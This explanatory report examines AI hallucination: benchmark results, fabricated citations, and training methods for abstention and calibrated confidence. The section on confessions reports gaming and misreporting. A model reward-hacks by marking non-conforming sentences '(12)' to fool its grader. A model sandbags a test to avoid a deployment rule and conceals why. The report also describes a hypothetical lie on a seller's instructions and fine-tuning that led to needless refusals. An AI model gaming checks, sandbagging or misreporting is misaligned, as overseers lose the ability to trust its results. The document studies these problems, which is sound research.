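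Both results are about certainty in the long run. The negative one rules out a detector that is guaranteed to be correct eventually, but it does not rule out one that is right most of the time. The positive one, like Gold's result, requires a correct label for every possible string. The detector also gives only one answer for the whole model, however rarely the model errs.

To abstain, a model needs to detect that it hasn't learned the answer, not that an answer is false. A database can detect that a date is missing from its records without being able to tell whether a proposed date is true. The theorem therefore limits outside checkers more than it limits a model's ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

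### What perfect calibration would achieve

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes errors. If it answers only when its confidence is at least t, at most a fraction 1 − t of its answers are wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, which suits a penalty of nine points per error, up to one answer in ten may be wrong. The actual fraction is one minus the model's average confidence in the answers it gives.

Take an invented model that faces 1,000 questions:

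| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 4 |
| 92% | 200 | 184 | 16 |
| 80% | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The next table shows the results at several thresholds. The last column counts the questions that the model abstained from but would have answered correctly.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate | Wrong share of the answers given | Right answers withheld |
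|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 31 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 91 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 211 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 395 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 prevents 119 errors and loses 31 right answers, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 prevents only 16 errors and loses 184 right answers. This model would have to abstain on every question to avoid all errors, because even its most confident answers are wrong 1% of the time.

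A useful confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as match the model's average accuracy, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that separation. A second model might also get 791 of the 1,000 questions right but report 79.1% confidence in every answer. It is also perfectly calibrated, yet at a threshold of 0.75 it answers every question and makes 209 errors, and at 0.9 it answers none. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

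If a model assigned 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, a threshold would remove all the errors and keep all the right answers. A model could conceivably come close to this on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. It can be almost certain of a birthday it has stored reliably, while any date it guesses for a birthday it has never seen has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Confidence is intermediate for facts the model has half learned, names it recognises without knowing the detail, and questions that require judgement. On these, even a model that estimates its own reliability perfectly must either make some errors or withhold some right answers.

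## What hallucination rates across models show

If mathematics fixed how often models confabulate, models with similar knowledge should make similar numbers of errors on the same hard questions. No theorem strictly implies this for assistants, but it is roughly what we would expect if post-training could do little about the errors. If training instead determines how readily a model guesses, the numbers should differ a lot between developers.

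### How AA-Omniscience counts guesses

AA-Omniscience is useful because it counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions from authoritative sources, and used the results of leading models to make sure the set was hard. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader, another language model, counts "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and an admission of not knowing as an abstention.

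The models have no search engine or other tools. Each model's instructions tell it to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't state a specific penalty for wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. The net score, which the original paper calls the Omniscience Index, is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. Any two of these figures determine the third. For example, a model with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46 gave 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to get 32 right, and its hallucination rate is the share of those 32 that it answered wrongly, 22/32 or about 69%.

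### From late 2025 to late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on this version, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54.

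The table converts the published figures into answers per 100 questions. The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does. GPT-6 Astra's row uses an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%, from press reports of November 2026. The model did not get 38.4% of the questions fully right, and 38.4 × 0.498 gives about 19 hallucinated answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
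|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 62 | 19 | 19 | 50% |
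| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Version 1.1 | under 49 | 2 to 4 | about half or more | 4% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The ranges for Gemini 4 Argon follow from its hallucination rate and from its absence from the top three net scores, the third of which was 46.)

Models with similar accuracy differ in how often they guess. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of the questions right, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100. GPT-6 Astra got only about three more right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave four times as many wrong answers. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge determines its error rate. It fits the view that what a model does when it lacks an answer depends largely on training, although a leaderboard can't show which part of training was responsible.

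The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, yet their hallucination rates were 26% and about 70%. The rates differ because Fable answered far more questions correctly, and the rate is calculated only over questions a model did not answer correctly.

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by guessing less, and OpenAI's models have done both. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100 questions because the newer model knew more. It was just as ready to guess, and its hallucination rate rose slightly. GPT-6 Astra then cut wrong answers to 19. If it had kept GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, its greater knowledge would only have brought them down to 33, so most of this second improvement came from guessing less.

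### Abstaining and choosing well

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by being cautious about everything. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was a third of GPT-5's. But of the answers each model gave, excluding partly right ones, 42% of Haiku's were right, compared with 44% of GPT-5's, so a user had no more reason to trust a definite answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

Gemini 4 Carbon is different, because about 93% of its definite answers were right. If it had abstained at random, it would have needed to be able to answer about 93% of all the questions correctly to reach that rate, and the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 68%. So it must be fairly good at telling which questions it can answer. That supports the claim that models can recognise many of the gaps in their knowledge.

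It also suggests that a model that abstains can withhold a smaller share of its right answers than in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where a model had to withhold 52%. If Gemini 4 Carbon could have answered 68 questions in 100 correctly, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, then it withheld about nine of those right answers, or 14%. The comparison is rough because we don't know how many questions Carbon would get right if it had to guess.

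Gemini 4 Carbon's caution loses some answers, but it is still the better model if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Below that threshold, Claude Fable 5.1 is better.

### Reasons for caution about the rates

The table combines different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis says most models score lower on version 1.1 because of the questions it removed, so the gains since 2025 may be larger than they look. But the original questions were partly selected for being hard for the models of 2025, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Neither effect could plausibly explain the difference between 5 and 22 wrong answers on the same version.

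Settings matter less than the choice of model, at least for the net score. On the last version 1 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. The invitation to abstain could matter more. People don't usually tell a chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, so a model that abstains when invited to might still guess in ordinary use.

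Rates from different tests can't be compared. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Even the higher figure for Astra is less than a tenth of its rate on AA-Omniscience, because OpenAI measured something else.

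No capable model has reached zero on AA-Omniscience. The lowest rate on the version 1 leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that presumably declined to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would score zero on their index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is more impressive, but it also left about half or more of the questions without a full answer. These results fit the arguments from missing data and limited memory, according to which a model can avoid errors about arbitrary facts only by leaving some questions unanswered.

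A model can have a hallucination rate of zero on a narrow test. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own biography, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. But GPT-5 had one of the highest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. Its result on the biography questions probably reflects the questions more than the model, because knowing how to respond to one person's name is much easier than judging thousands of obscure facts.

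### Long conversations with citations

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *HalluHard*, where each claim needs a source. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model then generated two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns.

Outside programming, the researchers extracted individual claims from the answers and had an automated judge look up the cited sources, including the full text where possible. A claim counted as a hallucination if its reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. This definition is broader than confabulation, because it includes true statements with the wrong citation. For programming, they checked whole responses for packages and functions that don't exist.

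The table gives their results in percent for two models. The last two columns cover only the questions about research papers.

| | Average hallucination rate | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| The same, with web search | 38.2 | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| The same, with web search | 30.2 | 7.0 | 29.5 |

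Web search nearly eliminated wrong references, but models still attributed claims to papers that didn't contain them. Search works much better on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

They suggest that the difference comes from how often information appears in the training data. Paper titles are repeated all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the full text. That fits the statistical and memory arguments for a model without search. Models with search could often find the necessary text but hadn't read it, because they couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. They described the papers anyway, when they could have said they hadn't read them.

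Hallucinations became more common in later turns, except in programming, where the questions usually got narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, so part of the increase came from models repeating earlier mistakes. More reasoning did not always reduce hallucinations. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% throughout.

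The judge agreed with human annotators on about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Errors of that size can't explain the main differences. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the figures don't describe current models.

### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues also compared short questions about obscure artworks and papers with the same questions about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to make up answers about the obscure ones. An obscure title may appear in the training data often enough for a model to recognise it without knowing the answer, while an invented title does not appear at all. This explanation fits the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that misfired on names the model recognised. Fan and colleagues add that a guess about a real item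 has some chance of being right, which also fits the incentive argument.

Some models confabulate even about things that don't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) gave a small model that runs on users' own devices 110 questions with false premises, such as questions that ask about a property of something nonexistent. The model confidently made up an answer to 69.1% of them. The reported differences between it and three comparable small models imply rates of about 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. The on-device model almost never refused a question that had an answer, but it often answered false-premise questions it should have refused.

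Limited memory is a poor explanation for a tenfold difference between models of comparable size. A model also needs no stored facts to decline a question about something that doesn't exist, as long as it can detect that the name is unfamiliar. This difference is therefore good evidence that much of this kind of confabulation is avoidable.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Some errors have nothing to do with obscure facts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions, and each model attempts them repeatedly.

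The lenient score gives credit if a model succeeds at least once in four attempts, while the strict score requires it to succeed on all four. Even a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all four only 89% of the time.

The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right. When scored on whole families, all five reached 100% under the lenient rule but averaged 85.8% under the strict one. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best strict score, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

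These failures fit better with what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that has the information but doesn't use it reliably, than with the singleton bound. The bound can't explain them, since the information is in the prompt and the leading models get every family right at least some of the time. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so most are not confabulations about the world. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

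Kelly and colleagues blame the way developers evaluate models, because the usual tests reward a model's best performance and hide occasional failures. This resembles the argument about binary grading, but the remedy is different. A model that is right on most attempts should become more consistent rather than abstain, since abstaining would forfeit many correct answers. Because the model's answers vary, comparing several of them would reveal many of the errors. The exam's original prompts were chosen partly because at least one of five models had failed them, so scores on it are lower than they would be on easy questions in general.

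### References that don't exist

All of these tests use questions that researchers chose. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for confabulations already in the scientific literature. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

They searched for each cited title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, and checked what remained on Google Scholar. Some real references still had no match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they used the earlier share as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. The method estimates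 the total number of fake references but does not identify which ones are fake.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025. Most of the invented references were spread across many papers that each had a few. They were more common in papers and fields whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

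Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because they count only titles that don't exist. Their count would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain, and results from HalluHard suggest that this is the more common error when models can search.

These percentages are far below the fabrication rates in experiments where models supply the references, because authors still find many references themselves and remove some of the fakes. The rates depend on the models, how many authors use them, and how carefully authors check their references. The rise through 2025 may only mean that more people relied on models, so it doesn't show that the models got worse.

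The singleton bound doesn't account for invented references, and the study can't show why models produced them. When an invented reference listed real people as authors, they had on average 68.8% more publications than those listed on comparable genuine references. This fits the evidence on familiar names, since models seem to readily attach well-known names to titles they have made up.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten models and found that every fabrication followed an explicit request to cite. In 3,030 responses without such a request, the models gave no formal citations. The paper's conclusion that this kind of hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic" goes too far, since a model that cites nothing cannot invent a citation but may still invent facts. Still, the finding shows that fabricated citations depend heavily on a demand for a specific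 answer, and a model could respond to that demand by admitting that it has no reference to give.

The same study found that only 16.5% of all the citations were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models agreed on. Different models rarely seem to invent the same reference, so agreement among them is a much better sign that a paper exists than the confidence of any one model.

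## What each view implies for honesty training

Models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they guess, so training must affect confabulation a good deal. The right training goal is less obvious. Suppose someone asks a model for a birthday that never appeared in its training data. A developer who wants no falsehoods would train the model to answer only when it is certain, so it would say "I don't know". A less strict developer might train it to answer whenever it has more than, say, a 75% chance of being right. Or the developer might let the model name a date, as long as it adds that the date is almost certainly wrong.

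Even if the arguments for unavoidability are right, a model can avoid all falsehoods by abstaining often enough, unless abstentions count as errors, as they can for Xu and colleagues. The statistical theorem shows only that such a model loses coverage and distributional calibration. The argument from limited memory is a bigger problem for thresholds and reported confidence. If a model stores some falsehoods with the same confidence as facts, as Guo and Li's theory predicts, training can make its confidence reports accurate on average without exposing those errors.

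People who blame scoring usually want models to answer only above a confidence threshold, ideally one stated in the question. But someone has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI specifies only a ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a penalty of 0.01 for errors fits that ranking, and so does a penalty of 99. Guessing is worthwhile at a 1% chance of being right under the first penalty, but only at 99% under the second.

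### Confabulating and lying

Honesty training can target two different faults, confabulation and lying. The chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB were confabulating, because they had no grounds for what they asserted. A model lies when it asserts something it represents as false, for example if it has read that a product is faulty but follows the seller's instructions to tell a customer that the product works.

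Training a model against either lying or confabulation need not affect the other. To train against lying, a developer compares the model's statements with its answers to neutral questions. If those answers vary, as with an invented birthday, the model has no belief to contradict, so this training never penalizes the invention. To train against confabulation, a developer compares the model's answers with the facts, usually on plain questions. These give the model no reason to assert what it represents as false, so it rarely lies during this training and is rarely penalized for lying. It might still lie when an instruction gives it a reason to.

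### Rewards with three outcomes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model responds to the same question several times. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The table shows the advantages for three invented groups of four responses. The two-way reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

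| Group of four responses | Advantage of abstaining, two-way reward | Advantage of abstaining, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| One abstention, three wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| One right, one abstention, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Two right, one abstention, one wrong | −1.00 | −0.30 |

An abstention never has a positive advantage under the two-way reward. Under the three-way reward it earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the group's average reward is negative, meaning wrong answers outnumber right ones. The 50% threshold therefore applies to each question separately, based on the model's own answers, so nobody has to work out in advance what the model knows.

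Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. They compared this with R-Tuning, an older method. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", and they fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. The table gives average percentages over the four sets, without search.

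| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

R-Tuning reduced right answers by 38% and wrong answers by 37%, which is no better than abstaining at random. The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 61% and right answers by only 3%. Both methods started from the same model, so it must have contained some usable information about which questions it could answer, which R-Tuning failed to use.

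The fairest baseline for measuring lost accuracy is the two-way reward, which a developer who cared only about accuracy would use. Compared with it, the three-way reward produced 16% fewer right answers and 68% fewer wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the reductions were 35% and 82%. Both trade-offs were better than that of Yona and colleagues' simulated model, which lost 52% of its right answers to avoid 80% of its wrong ones. When the models could read retrieved documents, the three-way reward still reduced Llama's accuracy from 52.2% to 44.4%, while its error rate fell from 47.7% to 18.8%.

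Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
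| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as the incentive account predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they judge this by right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

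Wei and colleagues tried to teach a model what it doesn't know by giving a full point for "I don't know" on questions that the original model had never answered correctly. This lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the list of unknown questions went out of date because the model's knowledge changed during training.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The reward is

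c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last expression, the term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score for any answer. A model that states 90% confidence when its chance of being right is 60% loses 0.09 on average, as does one that states 30%. An honest model scores p² on average, which increases with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

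Scoring rules that give the best expected score for reporting p honestly are called proper. Some proper rules can still favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is c plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Honest confidence is still best for any given answer. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns 0. The certainly wrong answer earns more whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

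They warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could also lead large models to give false answers with 0% confidence. This isn't quite lying, because the 0% signals that the user shouldn't believe the answer. But it shows how a reward designed to stop unfounded confidence could teach a model to assert what it represents as false.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one necessary paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that many answers would be uncertain. They trained other versions on mathematics. The table shows percentages, and "new tests" are averages over five or six question sets from outside the training task.

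| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tests | Calibration error, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, HotpotQA | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |
| Base model, mathematics | 56.1 | 39 | 47.8 | 45 |
| Correctness reward | 72.9 | 26 | 52.5 | 49 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 72.7 | 10 | 50.9 | 25 |

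Rewarding honest confidence lowered accuracy by less than one point on the training tasks. On new tests, the usual reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while adding the Brier term made it much better. Even with the Brier term, the calibration error was still large, at more than 20 points. When the model answered the same question several times on new subjects, it sometimes gave incompatible answers with confidence figures that added up to more than 100%.

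Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the instructions did. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points, even without writing such an analysis.

This method teaches a model to attach a confidence to each answer rather than to abstain. The model trained on HotpotQA still answered 38% of the questions wrong, but a user or another program could use its confidence to discard doubtful answers. On new tests, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50, or chance, for a model trained with the usual reward. That is useful, but discarding answers below a confidence threshold would leave many errors unless it also removed many right answers.

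### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Developers can also teach abstention by example, but the results are uneven. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning can leave a model too cautious or too ready to answer. After Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning, one such method, to Llama using CRAG, the model abstained on 91.3% of school-level maths problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training. With the three-way reward instead, it abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

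One variant of R-Tuning teaches a model to abstain on the half of the questions it is most uncertain about. That share is the same however many questions the model can answer, so a model that can answer 90% of them learns to abstain on many it could have got right. To count needless refusals, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides test questions into those the original model answered correctly and those it didn't, then checks which ones the fine-tuned model still answers. Lucky guesses count as knowledge under this measure, so it somewhat overstates needless refusals.

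Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, studied questions about facts that change over time. One question was who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre", but the right response was "No Answer" because she had divorced in 1965. That question has no answer, unlike a question about a birthday the model doesn't know. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of question and notes that much of the work on abstention covers only the first. A model can learn to recognize that a document contains no answer without learning to recognize gaps in its own memory.

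Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on worked reasoning from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning. The small model gave exactly the right answer to 43.4% of the easier questions and 35.8% of the harder ones, slightly more than GPT-4o. However, how often it abstained depended heavily on the share of training questions that were unanswerable. It rarely abstained when the share was 12.4%, and abstained on everything when the share was 50%.

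The reward may explain part of this. Leaving aside points for formatting, a correct "No Answer" earned 1 and an exactly right answer earned 2. Abstaining on an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one earned 0. A model certain to get the answer exactly right if the question was answerable would therefore have a higher expected reward from answering whenever the chance that the question was unanswerable was below two-thirds.

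Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to other subjects. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and the version they used includes 1,531 questions with no answer. About 240 of the MMLU questions in their test had no answer. The table shows how many times each model abstained.

| | SQuAD, rightly | SQuAD, needlessly | MMLU, rightly | MMLU, needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
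| Qwen2.5 1.5B, before | 1,266 | 1,047 | 18 | 103 |
| After fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 | 28 | 133 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 193 | 19 | 17 | 60 |
| After fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 | 42 | 92 |

Reinforcement learning on the easier questions made the small model almost stop abstaining on other subjects. Fine-tuning helped the larger model on SQuAD but also made it abstain needlessly much more often. Neither method taught a model to handle unanswerable MMLU questions.

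TruthRL transferred better. Llama was trained only on CRAG, yet it made far fewer errors on the other three factual datasets and didn't become more cautious in mathematics. But on MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong without search, so it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The two studies used different model sizes, rewards and kinds of question, so it isn't clear why only one kind of training transferred. TruthRL based abstention on the model's own failures, which seems more likely to teach a general skill than labels that depend on a document.

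### Confessions after the answer

A developer can also leave the answer unchanged and train the model to report honestly on it afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

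In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, such as cheating and hallucination, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. By OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all responses, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehavior.

The reward model doesn't need access to the truth about each answer, and it can even be inaccurate. OpenAI deliberately used a weak reward model for a task with strict rules about the number of words in each sentence. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the reward model accepted more and more bad answers. The same reward model scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the trained model confessed to nearly all its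 failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When asked to confess, the model could try to fool the judge again, with a 50% chance of success, or it could point to the line of code where it cheated, which is easy to verify. Honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half of the time.

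That argument works for cheating because a model that cheats on purpose has evidence of what it did. It works much less well for confabulation, because a model that invents a birthday without detecting the gap in its knowledge has no such evidence to report, and a judge without the facts can't refute a confession that reports no problem. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that almost all the missing confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. Confessions therefore seem better suited to lies and deliberate shortcuts than to unfounded claims, though the list of uncertainties could reveal a guess when the model has some internal sign that it is guessing.

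Training didn't improve every kind of confession. Barak and colleagues report an apparent decline in confessions on a test in which a model might answer badly on purpose to avoid a rule against deploying models that score above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted that it had given wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the rule. OpenAI also stresses that the experiment was small and that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. The user still receives the invented birthday, and learns of the doubt only if someone asks for the confession and passes it on.

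### Vague answers and long ones

All the rewards for answers depend on a grader that can tell right answers, wrong answers and abstentions apart, but many replies don't fit these categories. If the grader accepts "sometime in autumn" as Adam Kalai's birthday, the model can learn to be vague. A hedged guess such as "possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure" is a worse problem if the grader accepts it when the date is right but treats it as an abstention when the date is wrong, because the guess can then earn a point but never lose one. The model then has the same incentive to guess as under binary grading, even though the official rule penalizes errors.

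Strict matching, which Damani and colleagues used for HotpotQA, avoids this. But it marks some right answers as wrong because of their wording, and it can't be used for essays. Looser matching can also fail. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the exact-match part of their reward with a measure of similarity in meaning, exact accuracy on the easier questions fell from 43.4% to 34.4%. They suspect the model learned to produce plausible wrong answers that resembled the right ones.

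Wei and colleagues used three language models to grade the TruthRL answers on CRAG, and the measured error rate stayed between 18.2% and 20.2%. So the result doesn't depend on a single judge, but all three could share a tendency to accept vague answers.

Long answers are even harder to grade. A model may have good grounds for only twenty of the thirty claims in a biography, and if it abstained from writing the whole text, it would leave out those twenty too. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) reports that its method matched or outperformed earlier ones on both long and short answers. A model can also omit only the claims it doubts, as Kang and colleagues' more cautious model did in its shorter, vaguer texts about obscure subjects. An honest writer might do the same, but a grader who counts only false claims can't tell whether a model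 is omitting doubtful claims or avoiding anything specific.

An abstention can be useful even when the user wants an answer, because it shows that someone or something else should try the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed questions between models trained with different penalties, and in another version asked the same model again after it abstained. Both methods did better than majority voting over many answers and needed less computation. A model trained to abstain may therefore be more useful in a larger system than its own accuracy suggests.

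### What laboratories report

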